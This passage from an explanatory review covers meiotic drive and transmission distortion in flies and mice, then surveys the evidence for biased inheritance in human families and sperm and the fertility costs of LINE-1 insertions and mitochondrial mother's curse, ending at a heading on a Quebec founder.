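*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes a gene in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* called *Distorter on the X*, or *Dox*. Meiotic drive is the usual name for transmission distortion that arises as eggs or sperm form. In males, *Dox* disrupts developing sperm that carry the Y chromosome, so more than 80% of an affected male's offspring are daughters, all of whom inherit *Dox*.

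Biologists rarely see such broods, because an autosomal gene called *Not much yang*, or *Nmy*, restores the normal sex ratio. *Nmy* began as a stray copy of *Dox*. Part of the copy is repeated in reverse, so the RNA made from it folds into a hairpin. The cell cuts this RNA into pieces about 21 letters long that match the RNA from *Dox*, and uses them to silence *Dox*. Some maize plants may have a similar defence, built from broken copies of a gene that another selfish element needs. A distorter therefore provides the DNA from which its own suppressor can evolve, at least when it works through a gene that the cell must transcribe into RNA.

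Selection strongly favors other genes that suppress *Dox*, both because *Dox* destroys half of the male's sperm and because it makes sons scarce. Every fly has one father and one mother, so if a population has four daughters for every son, each son must on average have four times as many offspring as each daughter. If a daughter counts as 1 and a son as 4, a brood of eight daughters and two sons is worth 16 to an autosomal gene, while a brood of five daughters and five sons is worth 25. The benefit of suppressing *Dox* grows as *Dox* becomes more common.

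*Dox*-like genes have multiplied on the X chromosomes of *D. simulans* and two closely related species over roughly 250,000 years. Each species has two autosomal genes whose hairpin RNAs appear to target different members of the family.

Further evidence from flies fits the models well. Scott and West cite a survey of natural populations of *D. simulans* in which populations with stronger distortion also had stronger suppression. They also cite laboratory populations of two fly species that evolved suppressors after exposure to an X-linked distorter. A suppressor of another sex-ratio distorter went from rare to nearly universal in about five generations. When researchers cross different fly species, the sex ratio of the offspring can shift sharply because some offspring inherit a distorter without the gene that had suppressed it.

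The sex ratio may be an unusually favourable test, though. A brood with almost no sons is easy to notice, so geneticists find sex-ratio distorters more easily than others. Presgraves and colleagues warn that the best-known cases may therefore be unrepresentative.

### The t-haplotype and the sex-chromosome conflict in mice

House mice have a far more damaging element, the t-haplotype, which the rest of their genome does not seem to have suppressed. It is a block of genes on chromosome 17, an autosome. A male with one copy passes it to 90–100% of his offspring.

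Presgraves and colleagues outline the mechanism, which resembles a poison combined with an antidote. At least four genes in the block are active early in sperm production, and their products can reach sperm with and without the t-haplotype. These products appear to disrupt a protein that controls the beating of the sperm's tail. Later, sperm that carry the t-haplotype make an altered version of the protein, which stays inside them and partly restores their swimming. Sperm without the t-haplotype swim badly and seldom reach an egg.

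Five inversions, which are reversed stretches of DNA, keep the block from swapping segments with a normal chromosome 17. This holds the poison and the antidote together, but it also makes it harder for selection to remove harmful mutations from the block, and many have built up. A mouse that inherits two copies of the block dies or is sterile, depending on the variant.

This harm limits how common the t-haplotype can become. Suppose the variant is lethal in two copies and male carriers transmit it 95% of the time. If a male carrier mates with a female who lacks it, nearly all the offspring are carriers and none die from having two copies. If he mates with a female carrier, about 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the offspring inherit two copies and die. As the t-haplotype becomes more common, carriers mate with each other more often, so a larger share of their offspring die.

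In wild populations, between zero and about 30% of mice carry it. At 30%, with random mating, 9% of matings would be between two carriers, and the population would lose about 4% of its offspring because they inherited two copies. That loss is severe for the affected families but modest for the population, given that this is one of the most extreme cases of transmission distortion known in mammals.

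According to Leigh's argument, a suppressor of the t-haplotype should have spread, but researchers have searched extensively and know of none. The t-haplotype appears to be ancient, so suppressors have had plenty of time to evolve. The same is true of a sex-ratio distorter in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why some selfish elements readily give rise to suppressors while others do not. Scott and West's models do not strictly cover the t-haplotype, because it gains by disabling rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the mouse. But it still causes other genes to leave fewer offspring, so it is an exception to the idea that the majority of genes will suppress whatever harms them.

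The mouse sex chromosomes show the more usual outcome. *Slx* and *Slxl1* are related genes on the X chromosome, and *Sly* is their counterpart on the Y. All three are active in developing sperm. *A Genetic Basis for a Postmeiotic X Versus Y Chromosome Intragenomic Conflict* (Cocquet and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments that reduced the activity of these genes. Males with reduced *Slx* and *Slxl1* but normal *Sly* had significantly more sons than males with all three reduced. Males with reduced *Sly* but normal *Slx* and *Slxl1* tended to have more daughters. The X-linked genes thus favour transmission of the X, and *Sly* favours transmission of the Y.

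Biologists had suspected such a conflict since the 1990s, when they noticed that males missing part of the Y chromosome had too many daughters. According to *The Conflict within and the Escalating War between the Sex Chromosomes* (Good 2012), evidence that the X and Y of mammals had evolved against each other was elusive until this experiment. Ordinary male mice show little sign of the conflict because the opposing genes balance. Its history is visible mainly in the number of copies of these genes, roughly 50 to 150 in house mice, depending on the population. *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, a review of transmission distortion in mammals, attributes this multiplication to an arms race. The extra copies have added DNA to the mouse genome without any obvious loss of offspring.

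### Telling a weak distorter from a false alarm

Large biases in inheritance are easy to detect once a cross exposes them, but small ones are easily confused with differences in survival. If 54% of the surviving offspring have one version of a gene, that version may have been overrepresented among the eggs, or offspring with the other version may have died more often.

An experiment with the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* seemed to find a distorter of this size. Researchers crossed two inbred strains, crossed the daughters back to a parental strain, and sequenced the pooled DNA of thousands of offspring. Near the centre of chromosome 3, the daughters seemed to transmit one strain's version about 54% of the time. When they were crossed back to the other strain, that version made up about 27% of the pooled DNA at that site instead of the expected 25%. The bias appeared in embryos as well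 as adults, and only when the mother had both versions, so early death of offspring seemed an unlikely explanation.

Barbash, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Testing a candidate meiotic drive locus identified by pool sequencing*, repeated the cross with individual flies. They inserted a gene for a green fluorescent protein near the suspected distorter and a gene for a red one at the same place in the other strain, then counted 10,699 offspring in two sets of crosses. The suspected distorter was inherited by 48.6% of offspring in one set and 47.4% in the other. Both figures were slightly but statistically significantly below 50%, whereas a distorter should be inherited by more than half.

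The green marker itself was probably the cause. In a control cross within one strain, where no difference between strains could cause a bias, only 48.5% of offspring had the marker, presumably because it slightly reduced survival. This reduction was too small to hide the original effect. With a true 54:46 bias, about 52.5% of offspring would still have had the marker, and the test was large enough to detect that.

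The original result had passed several sensible checks, but a direct count did not reproduce it. Barbash and colleagues suggest that the pooled DNA may have been misleading because flies with some genotypes have more cells, or more DNA per cell, and so contribute more than their share. They also acknowledge that the marker might affect survival differently in different strains, and recommend swapping the colours to test this.

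Researchers have confirmed other distorters, including *R2d2*, a stretch of DNA on mouse chromosome 2 that one laboratory strain has in about 36 copies. Females often transmit it to more than half of their pups. Females with this bias also have smaller litters, but Didion and colleagues ruled out the death of embryos without *R2d2* as the full explanation, as Zanders and Malik (2015) describe in *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)*. The litters were not small enough to account for the bias. The number of pups with *R2d2*, not just their share, was also higher than in crosses without a bias, which deaths among the other pups could not have caused. In one female whose repeats had collapsed from about 34 copies to 11, the bias disappeared and the litters were larger.

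Some females with many copies of *R2d2* show no bias, perhaps because they have a suppressor. Zanders and Malik note that suppressors are one reason biologists have confirmed so few distorters. Heavy use of inbred laboratory animals is another, since an animal with two identical copies of a gene cannot transmit one more often than the other.

### Harm that can persist

In Scott and West's models, a distorter can persist indefinitely if it reduces fitness less than its suppressor does. They argue that this allows only trivial harm, since silencing one gene with small RNAs, as *Nmy* does, probably reduces fitness very little. That is plausible, but they infer it largely from how the silencing works. The models also follow one trait at a time, and a body has many. If suppression reduces the number of offspring by 1%, twenty distorters that affect different traits and each cause a reduction of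 just under 1% could together reduce it by about 18%. If suppression reduces it by only 0.1%, twenty distorters just below that threshold could together reduce it by only about 2%. The total depends on how much suppression reduces fitness and how many weak distorters there are, and the models do not provide either number.

Patten and colleagues argue that selfish elements face two obstacles, whether they distort transmission or traits. The first is enforcement by the rest of the organism, which includes suppression. The second is that an element also needs its carrier to have offspring, so its fitness is partly aligned with the carrier's.

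Scott and West's condition for spreading shows how strong this alignment is. An element that reaches all of its carrier's offspring, rather than the usual half, at most doubles its transmission. It therefore cannot spread into a population that lacks it if it reduces the carrier's number of offspring by more than half, and it is not passed on at all if it prevents the carrier from having any.

Alignment is weaker when lost offspring are easy to replace. *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements* (Schenkel, Patten and Ågren, 2026) examines several kinds of transmission distorter, including maternal-effect killers, which are genes in a mother that kill the offspring who do not inherit them. Suppose a mother with one copy conceives four offspring with a father who has none, and the two without the gene die. If she does not replace them, the gene ends up in two offspring, the same number as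 if it had killed none. If she conceives again until four survive, all four carry it. She has then lost little except time and effort, so selection on her other genes to suppress the killer is weak.

Schenkel and colleagues found that mating systems and the way a population divides into groups can have a similar effect. In general, more extreme selfishness can evolve when a death makes room for another individual to survive. This complicates the parliament argument, because selfish elements often flourish where they only slightly reduce the number of surviving offspring. Counting selfish elements would then overstate how much they reduce reproduction, but we would underestimate the conflict if we counted only surviving offspring.

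### From flies and mice to humans

The t-haplotype shows that a mammal can carry a genetic element that passes to nearly all of a male's offspring and is deadly in two copies, and that such an element can persist without a known suppressor. Mammalian inheritance does not rule out something similar in humans. Scott and West's models, however, suggest that conflict among genes should leave most human traits close to the individual optimum. They describe this as the most common outcome and do not claim that large distortions never evolve.

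Neither the models nor the crosses show how large the conflict is in humans. To estimate it from the models, researchers would need to know how much suppression reduces human fitness and how often distorters and suppressors arise. The crosses measure only particular elements in particular species, and seeing no distortion does not rule out conflict, because suppressed conflict looks the same as no conflict until populations mix. *Battle of the Sex Chromosomes*, a study of the competing *Slx* and *Sly* proteins, notes that such conflicts usually come to light in matings between subspecies or in genetically altered animals. Researchers cannot arrange either in humans, so they have to look for biased inheritance in existing families and in sperm, where an apparent 54:46 ratio is no easier to interpret than it was in flies.

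Suppressed conflict matters less for human fertility than for the history of the genome. A silenced distorter does not reduce anyone's number of children, apart from any harm done by keeping it silent, so it cannot explain why people have fewer than they could. An active one might, but the examples from flies and mice suggest looking for its effects in sperm, eggs and the survival of young. *Dox*, the t-haplotype and *Slx* act on developing sperm, and *R2d2* acts on eggs. The animals go on mating as before, but some sons are never conceived and some embryos or pups die.

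## Tests for biased inheritance in human families and sperm

A geneticist who suspects transmission distortion in mice can breed hundreds of pups from one male. Human families are much smaller, so even a strong bias is hard to detect in a single family. If a father of three passed on one of his two versions of a gene 90% of the time, all three children would inherit it in 73% of cases, but the same result would occur in about 13% of cases without any bias. Researchers have therefore pooled families, counted sperm, and tracked the sexes of children through long genealogies.

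### Siblings who share too much

Two siblings normally inherit the same copy of a gene from a given parent half of the time. Distortion makes them match more often. If a parent passes one copy to a fraction p of the children, two children match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% for a fair draw and 50.5% if p is 0.55. Sharing rises whichever copy is favored, so researchers can average it over the whole genome without knowing in advance which genes are distorted or which copies benefit.

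Zöllner, Wen and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Extensive Transmission Distortion in the Human Genome*, measured genetic sharing between siblings in 148 families of Hutterites in South Dakota, a community descended from a few founders. Average sharing across 1,086 pairs of siblings was 50.43%. Only 0.9% of simulations of fair inheritance in the same families produced sharing that high. No single place in the genome stood out, so if the excess was real, many genes must have contributed to it.

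Harmful mutations could also produce the excess, without any selfish genetic elements. If both parents carry one copy of a mutation that kills embryos with two copies, a quarter of their embryos die, and the surviving siblings share 55.6% of their DNA at that site instead of 50%. These deaths do not help the mutation spread. Zöllner and colleagues calculated that each such mutation would raise a family's average sharing across the whole genome by 0.068 percentage points, so about six per family would be needed to explain the excess. They considered that implausibly many for lethal mutations alone, though weaker effects on survival could contribute.

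Still, they favoured embryo survival as the main cause. Distortion in eggs or sperm usually affects only one sex, but the Hutterite siblings had similar excess sharing of their mothers' and fathers' DNA (50.23% and 50.42%). On the chromosomes with the most excess sharing, the excess also tended to occur in the same regions for both parents. Up to three-quarters of human conceptions may end in early loss, so there is ample opportunity for selection before birth. Fishman and McIntosh write in the *Annual Review of Genetics* that many processes that are not selfish can also skew inheritance in other species.

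The excess sharing may not be general. Zöllner and colleagues found 50.2% sharing in another set of 65 families, but only 49.9% in a large Icelandic data set. A later study of Dutch and Australian twins found slightly less sharing than expected. Paterson, Sun and Liu (2003), in *Transmission ratio distortion in families from the Framingham Heart Study*, found four regions with excess sharing among siblings in a long-running Massachusetts health study, but none was statistically significant after they accounted for searching the whole genome.

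### Misread genes

A more direct method is to count how often parents with two versions of a gene pass on each one. If b children inherit one version and c inherit the other, the usual test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). With 560 children against 440, this is 14.4. If both versions were equally likely to be inherited, a value at least that large would occur in only about one in 7,000 samples. But a scan of 350,000 independent sites would produce about 50 such values by chance. Researchers therefore set a much stricter threshold, which in a sample of 1,000 requires a split of at least roughly 584 to 416.

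Errors in reading DNA can easily produce a split of that size. Suppose 98% of the gene copies in a population are version A and 2% are version B, and a laboratory mistakenly records one A and one B for 1% of the parents who have two As. Those parents always pass on an A, so they look like parents with both versions who never pass on B. With random mating, this error would make parents with both versions appear to pass A to 60% of their children. The family's data would not reveal the error, because a child with two As could have a parent with one A and one B.

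In *Evaluating the Evidence for Transmission Distortion in Human Pedigrees*, Meyer, Arbeithuber and colleagues (2012) looked for distortion in 4,728 children from three groups: the Framingham study, the Hutterites, and families with autistic children. In 85 of the 100 strongest Framingham signals, the more common version seemed to have the advantage, which is the pattern that errors in reading DNA produce. Of the 263 significant Framingham sites that the researchers could check in the Hutterites, five showed the same bias, and about two would be expected to by chance. The researchers then retested the leading Hutterite sites with a different technology and concluded that most of those signals also reflected errors.

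This new scan examined individual sites and did not recalculate the 50.43% figure. Zöllner and colleagues had estimated that misreading could add at most about 0.1 percentage points to their average, because they could check each person against a large family tree. Still, the scan shows that an isolated signal deserves little weight, even in data that have passed several rounds of checks.

The data from the families with autistic children were cleaner and contained two more interesting candidates for biased inheritance. At a site on chromosome 10, parents passed on one version in 58.5% of 1,036 cases. Neighbouring sites showed the same bias, so a reading error was unlikely, and the bias did not depend on whether the child was autistic. But the bias was absent from the Framingham families, where a strong one should have been visible.

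The other candidate was a stretch of chromosome 6 where fathers, but not mothers, passed on one version 59.3% of the time. An earlier study of 30 European fathers had found a bias in almost the same place. Meyer and colleagues looked for the bias in 2,151 sperm from seven men and found that 1,067 carried the supposedly favored version and 1,084 carried the other. In case the favored version helped sperm swim, they also tested the fastest sperm from five men. Of these, 567 carried the favored version and 646 the other, which if anything suggests a bias against it. The Framingham fathers showed no matching bias either, and the researchers concluded that chance was the simplest explanation for both earlier findings.

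Other scans have had similar trouble. *Assessing transmission ratio distortion in extended families* (Bhatnagar, Greenwood and Labbe, 2016) found an unusually large number of signals in 20 Mexican American families, but could not reproduce them with a second statistical test. *Identification of Two Maternal Transmission Ratio Distortion Loci* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) discarded many Framingham signals as errors and kept two, both in transmission from mothers. *Detection of sexually antagonistic transmission distortions in trio datasets* (Lucotte, Albiñana and colleagues, 2022) studied 250 Dutch couples with one child each and identified six regions where parents seemed to pass one version more often to sons and the other more often to daughters. It suggests that the two versions may affect the survival of male and female embryos differently, which would be a trade-off between the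 sexes and need not involve any bias in eggs or sperm.

### Counting sperm

A man produces vastly more sperm than children, and researchers can see which gene copies sperm carry before any embryo has had a chance to die. Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022), in *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, analysed DNA sequences from 41,189 sperm from 25 men, with 969 to 3,377 sperm per man. Earlier studies of single sperm had used fewer than 500 per man and looked only at particular genes.

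The sequencing had read only about 1% of each sperm's genome, but a few readings are enough to tell which of the man's two copies of a chromosome a sperm has over a long stretch. This is because each chromosome in a sperm consists of a few long blocks copied from the man's own pair, usually with only one or two switches between them. Carioscia and colleagues wrote a program that used this pattern to fill in more than 99% of the sites. In simulated data of the same kind, over 99.9% of its entries were correct.

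No site showed significant distortion in any of the 25 men. The largest deviation was near the end of chromosome 2, where 56.2% of 1,571 sperm from one man carried the same version. Given the number of sites and men tested, chance alone would produce a deviation at least that extreme somewhere in the data about a quarter of the time.

Average sharing between sperm from the same man was 0.499996, almost exactly one half. A widespread bias in how men make sperm would probably have produced an excess here too, so the Hutterite excess fits better with embryo deaths or something peculiar to the Hutterite data. But a genome-wide average is a poor way to find a single distorter. A distorter carried by 58% of a man's sperm raises sharing to only 51.3% even at its own site, and its effect fades with distance along the chromosome.

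The search for individual sites was more sensitive. For a man with the average number of sperm, 1,711, the researchers had a 91% chance of detecting a version that reached 58% of them, and a 68% chance at 57%. At 55%, the chance would be only about one in eight. The distorter that escaped suppression in the earlier example from Scott and West's model was this weak, reaching only 55% of a carrier's offspring.

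A distorter that reached nearly every sperm might be mistaken for a gene of which the man had only one version. Carioscia and colleagues simulated 2,200 cases with 99% transmission and detected all of them, because nearby DNA on the chromosome still showed a strong bias. The real data contained some long stretches with only one version, but the DNA on either side did not show this bias.

### What the sperm could not show

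Twenty-five men are enough to find a common distorter but not a rare one. The chance that at least one of 25 men carries a distorter is 72% if 5% of all men carry it, and 22% if 1% do. Most of the donors had European ancestry, so the sample provides little evidence about distorters found mainly in other populations.

A sperm count also misses anything that happens after a man has produced the sperm. In mice, for example, the slow-swimming rivals of t-haplotype sperm would still be counted, so this study could miss a human version of the t-haplotype. Family studies would be better at finding one because they count children. A common version that reached 90% of a man's children would be hard to miss in several hundred families, though both methods could miss a rare one.

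The sperm data also can't show whether inheritance is biased in eggs, where bias may arise more easily. The cell division that makes sperm turns one cell into four sperm, but in women it produces a single egg and up to three small cells that degenerate. A chromosome can therefore be passed on more often if it tends to move towards the side that becomes the egg. Biologists have long suspected that centromeres, the parts of chromosomes that the cell's machinery pulls on during division, cause this kind of bias. Meyer and colleagues tested whether mothers passed on one version too often near the centromeres and found no strong signals. They took this as evidence against strong distortion in humans today, though brief episodes in the past remain possible. No one has tested human eggs on a scale close to that of the sperm study.

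Centromeres are also hard to examine because their DNA is repetitive. Carioscia and colleagues discarded about 30% of the variable sites in their data as unreliable, many of them in repetitive regions. Sperm inherit DNA in long blocks, so most distorters in a discarded region should still have skewed the inheritance of the readable DNA around them. But the researchers say they could have missed distorters at centromeres and the ends of chromosomes, where distorters occur in other species.

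Another form of biased inheritance affects pieces of DNA too short for this method to find. When paired chromosomes line up, a small patch of one can overwrite the matching patch of the other without any larger exchange. *Transmission distortion affecting human noncrossover but not crossover recombination* reports that in healthy men this copying can favour one version of a patch over another. Its authors think this bias is probably common. Over many generations the bias could make the favoured version universal, but it gives no advantage to the rest of the chromosome.

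Researchers would not detect some distorters in any cells they sampled, because everyone already carries them or a suppressor has silenced them. Mixing between populations can expose the silenced ones. Four of the donors probably had mixed ancestry and also showed no significant distortion, but four people are too few for a strong test.

### A family with too many sons

The sperm study covered the 22 autosomes but not the sex chromosomes. Biased inheritance of these can be tested without DNA, because each child's sex shows whether the father passed on his X or his Y. Genealogies also go back much further than genetic data.

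In *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans*, Baldwin-Brown, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) analyzed the recorded sexes of 76,445 people in the Utah Population Database, which goes back to the 1700s. Their program estimated the probability that each person carries a distorter from the sexes of their relatives across the family tree. It identified two families with unusually many sons and six with unusually many daughters.

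They concentrated on sons because an excess of daughters has a more ordinary explanation. A harmful mutation on the X chromosome can kill male embryos while sparing females who have a second, healthy copy of the gene. Such a mutation would not produce an excess of sons. The Y chromosome is also easy to trace because it passes from father to son almost unchanged.

One male line had an unusually high proportion of sons. Over seven generations, 33 men who should all have had the same Y chromosome fathered 89 children, of whom 60 (67%) were sons. If inheritance were fair, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur in about one in 1,000 lines of this size. Baldwin-Brown and colleagues think the excess was probably caused by a distorting Y chromosome.

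The strength of this evidence depends on how many lines the researchers tested. They describe the family as the only significantly male-biased one out of 26,865, but most of those lines were tiny, and they considered only lines with more than 75 children, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Correcting for multiple tests raised the probability of a chance result from 0.00102 to 0.0249, a factor of about 24, which suggests that only about two dozen lines were large enough to include. If all 26,865 lines had been as large as this family, chance alone would have produced more than 20 results as extreme. As the most extreme of about two dozen, the result is significant, but not overwhelmingly so.

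The result also depends on the expected share of boys. The calculation assumes that half of all children are boys, which is close to the 50.2% in the database, but the figure in Swedish records is 51.4%. If that were the right baseline for Utah, the corrected probability would rise to about 0.06, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The cutoff of 75 children may have introduced a further bias. Only sons continue a male line, so a line that happened to have many sons early on would be more likely to grow past the cutoff and be tested.

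Baldwin-Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a distorting Y would be surprising. Most known sex-ratio distorters are on the X, and the few on the Y are mostly in species such as mosquitoes, whose Y chromosomes have kept more of their genes. Mice are a partial exception, because of the conflict between *Slx* and *Sly*. Humans lack those two genes but have other families of repeated genes on the Y that are active in making sperm. Sperm from living men in the family could show whether their Y is a distorter, since one that killed X-bearing sperm would leave an obvious surplus of Y-bearing sperm. But the database is anonymous, so the researchers would first need an ethical way to identify and approach the family.

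### Fourteen million pairs of cousins

If genes that affect the sex of children were common, people whose brothers and sisters had mostly sons would tend to have more sons themselves. Brendan Zietsch led a study of Swedish population records that tested this with 14,015,421 pairs of cousins, and found that the sex of one cousin did not help to predict the sex of the other. Harper, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2026) report in *No Evidence of Genetic Basis to Variation in Human Offspring Sex Ratio* that the resulting estimate of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.00076 to 0.00196.

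The biologists Song and Zhang objected that this does not rule out genetic influence. Each child's sex is close to a coin toss, and most people have few children. If a man with two children had a 55% chance of a son each time, both would be sons about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for a man whose chance was 50%. A tendency to have sons could therefore be strongly heritable even if the mix of sons and daughters in families looked almost random.

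Song and Zhang calculated that even the Swedish study had less than a 0.1% chance of detecting a variant that makes up 10% of gene copies and changes the chance of a son by 10 percentage points. Harper and colleagues, who include Zietsch, point out that this cannot be right, because a test with the usual 5% threshold gives a positive result 5% of the time even when there is nothing to find. Song and Zhang had used the far stricter threshold meant for scans of millions of sites. With the correct 5% threshold, the chance of detection is 90%.

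The correction answers only part of the objection. Harper and colleagues also simulated a tendency influenced by many genes. If people's chances of having a son typically differed from the average by about 2.5 percentage points, and these differences were entirely genetic, an analysis of the Swedish data would detect the inherited tendency only 56% of the time. If the differences were twice as large, the analysis would almost certainly detect it, even if only 40% of the variation were genetic. The records therefore rule out large inherited differences across the population much more firmly than small ones. Harper and colleagues conclude that the simplest interpretation is that the sex ratio is not heritable in humans.

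Song and Zhang had also found a specific candidate variant in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. It makes up only 0.25% of copies of the gene, and people who carry it seem to have fewer sons. Harper and colleagues doubt that the effect is real, because a true signal usually extends to neighbouring variants, and these show no trace of it. They agree, though, that the variant is too rare for its effect to have been detectable in the Swedish records.

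The Swedish result is compatible with a distorter in one Utah family for the same reason. Heritability measures differences across a whole population, and a rare gene adds almost nothing to these, however strongly it affects the few people who have it. If one man in 1,000 had a Y chromosome that produced 67% sons, the children of brothers would tend to match in sex, because brothers share their father's Y, but the correlation over the population would be only about 0.0001. The Swedish records include 2.8 million pairs of cousins whose fathers are brothers, and chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.0006 in a sample of that size. If one man in 100 had such a Y, the correlation would be about 0.0012 and might well have been detectable in the records.

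So a strong Y-linked distorter could exist in Sweden, as long as it is rare. The Utah line is a reasonable candidate, but it is a single family, and researchers found it by searching for the most unusual case.

### Transmission and the number of children

Dai and Costain (2026), in *A systematic review and critical analysis of the evidence*, collected reports of human transmission distortion from the 1970s through 2025. They found 96 studies of 42 different variants, genes or regions, and judged the evidence to be "preliminary and/or conflicting". Many of the studies shared the same biases, and researchers had rarely confirmed a biological mechanism by experiment. After some fifty years of searching, researchers have not established a human counterpart to *Dox* or the t-haplotype. Common, strong distorters that act while men make sperm now look unlikely. There is much less evidence about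 rare or weak distorters, or about any that act in eggs.

Finding such a distortion would not in itself help to explain small families, because distortion changes which of a parent's gene copies the children inherit, not how many children the parent has. A father of two who passes on one version three-quarters of the time still has two children, who on average have 1.5 copies of that version between them instead of one. The 33 Utah fathers had an average of 2.7 children each, and the same number of births could have produced 45 daughters and 44 sons.

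A distorter can also reduce the number of children its carriers have, but researchers have to measure that effect separately. By Scott and West's condition, a new distorter that carriers pass to 58% of their offspring can spread only if it reduces the number of children they have by less than about 14%. It need not reduce that number at all, since a man may have sperm to spare and a couple can often replace an embryo lost early.

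Distortion would most plausibly leave people with fewer children by causing infertility. Baldwin-Brown and colleagues suggest that distorters might explain some of the high rate of infertility in men, since many distorters in other species damage sperm. So far this is only a suggestion. Five of the 25 sperm donors had known reproductive problems, such as sperm that failed to fertilize an egg or embryos that developed poorly, and their sperm showed no significant distortion either. Even if distorters cause some infertility, that would not explain why some people choose not to have children.

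## The harm that mobile DNA and mitochondria do to human fertility

A mobile element, a stretch of DNA that can copy itself to other places in the genome, can spread without breaking the 50:50 rule. Each copy may pass to exactly half of a parent's children, but the parent has more copies to pass on. The usual tests also miss mitochondrial DNA, because it comes only from the mother and there is no father's version to compare it with. Both kinds of DNA can reduce the number of children people have, and there is enough evidence to estimate roughly by how much.

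### How LINE-1 copies itself

LINE-1 is the only mobile element in humans that still makes the proteins it needs to copy itself. A complete LINE-1 is about 6,000 DNA letters long. The cell transcribes it into RNA and makes proteins from that RNA. One of these proteins, ORF2p, cuts a strand of DNA elsewhere in the genome and exposes a short run of the letter T. The LINE-1 RNA ends in a run of As, which pair with the Ts and hold the RNA in place while ORF2p copies it back into DNA. A cut in the other strand allows the second strand of the new copy to form. The original stays where it was, so the genome now has one more LINE-1.

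The copying often stops early and leaves a fragment that cannot copy itself again. Two other kinds of element, Alu and SVA, do not make ORF2p and depend on LINE-1 for it. Alu elements are about 280 letters long, and the human genome has over a million of them.

*Active Human Transposable Elements* (Vörösvácki, Szakállas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 45% of the human genome comes from mobile elements, including 17% from LINE-1 and 11% from Alu. Most of this copying happened long ago, so these percentages overstate the present conflict within the genome. Of at least 500,000 copies of LINE-1, only 80 to 100 can still move, according to *Mobile element insertions in rare diseases* (Wijngaard, Demidov and colleagues, 2023). A hundred complete copies would together have 600,000 letters, about 0.02% of the genome. Three to nine especially active copies produce about 80% of new LINE-1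 insertions.

Some of the old mobile DNA has become useful. Genes contain exons, which mostly code for protein. Cells can include or skip certain exons to make different proteins from one gene, and at least 5% of these optional exons came from Alu.

### New insertions and disease

Between 5% and 8% of babies have a mobile DNA insertion that neither parent had. The lower figure comes from *Whole-genome analysis reveals the contribution of non-coding de novo transposon insertions* (Borges-Monroy, Chu and colleagues, 2021), which studied 2,288 families with an autistic child. After correcting for insertions that its method would miss, the paper estimated one new Alu per 29 births, one LINE-1 per 117 and one SVA per 206, which adds up to one insertion per 21 births. Autistic children and their unaffected siblings had similar overall rates.

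Gardner, Prigmore and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution of retrotransposition to developmental disorders*, estimated one new insertion per 12–14 births, based on the variety of insertions that parents already carried. They also searched the exons of 9,738 children with severe developmental disorders and found that a new insertion had probably caused the disorder in four of them (0.04%). About 24% of the children in the wider project had a harmful new mutation of some kind in a gene known to cause such disorders, so new insertions account for roughly one in 600 of these cases.

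The share varies between diseases. Another study found insertions in 0.3% of patients with neurofibromatosis type 1, which causes tumours on nerves. Wijngaard and colleagues reanalysed DNA from more than 60,000 people and estimated that looking for insertions would lead to a diagnosis for one more patient in every 3,000 to 4,000.

These searches mostly covered exons and the DNA next to them, so they could have missed harmful insertions deep inside introns. Gardner, Prigmore and colleagues calculated that about 12 new insertions should have landed by chance in the introns of relevant genes in their 9,738 patients. If all 12 caused disease, the share of patients whose disease came from a new insertion would rise from 0.04% to about 0.17%. The true share is probably lower, because the intron insertions they could detect showed no sign of selection against them. But insertions in exons seem to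 be as harmful as other mutations that cut a protein short.

The damage is small partly because cells silence mobile elements in several ways. Cells attach methyl groups to the elements' DNA, which prevents transcription. A large family of proteins, the KRAB zinc fingers, binds to repeated sequences and recruits other proteins that silence those sequences. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, small RNAs called piRNAs match the RNA of mobile elements and guide proteins that cut it up, much as *Nmy* silences *Dox* in flies.

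Li, Aston and colleagues (2025), in *Direct identification of de novo mobile element insertions from single molecule sequencing*, cite evidence from mice and infertile patients that when the piRNA system fails to silence mobile DNA, LINE-1 can become active and sperm production can suffer. In their own study of sperm from 14 men, they found 7.4 new Alu insertions per 100 sperm. The rate rose by about 0.3 per 100 with each year of age, perhaps because silencing weakens. These insertions show that silencing is incomplete, though it may prevent much greater harm.

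### Why selection misses harm to men

Suppose a mitochondrial variant makes men infertile but has no effect on women. Men do not pass on their mitochondria anyway, and women who carry the variant have as many children as other women and pass it to all of them. So selection on the mitochondrial gene does not remove the variant, even though half of its carriers leave no descendants. Biologists call this the mother's curse.

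Frank and Hurst (1996), in *Mitochondria and male disease*, calculated how common such variants should become. If new copies of the variant arise by mutation at a rate μ, and a woman who carries it loses a fraction s_f of her reproduction, its frequency settles at about

q = μ/s_f

The formula does not include s_m, the loss to men. In their example, μ is 1 in 10,000, and the variant reduces reproduction by 1% in female carriers and by half in male carriers. The variant then reaches 1% of the population, so women lose an average of 0.01% of their reproduction and men lose 0.5%. If female carriers also lost half of their reproduction, selection would hold the variant at 0.02%, and each sex would lose an average of only 0.01%.

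Selection can still act against the variant in less direct ways. Men also pass on genes in the cell nucleus, so a nuclear mutation that compensates for the damage can spread. A man's condition may also affect women with the same mitochondrial DNA, such as a sister he would otherwise have helped. Keaney, Wong and colleagues point out in *Mother's curse and indirect genetic effects* that the simple theory leaves out such effects. Selection acts more directly on mutations that damage mitochondria in both sexes, and *Trans-generational maintenance of mitochondrial DNA integrity in oocytes during early folliculogenesis* cites evidence that some of these mutations become rarer as mothers pass on their mitochondria.

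### A woman who came to Quebec in 1669

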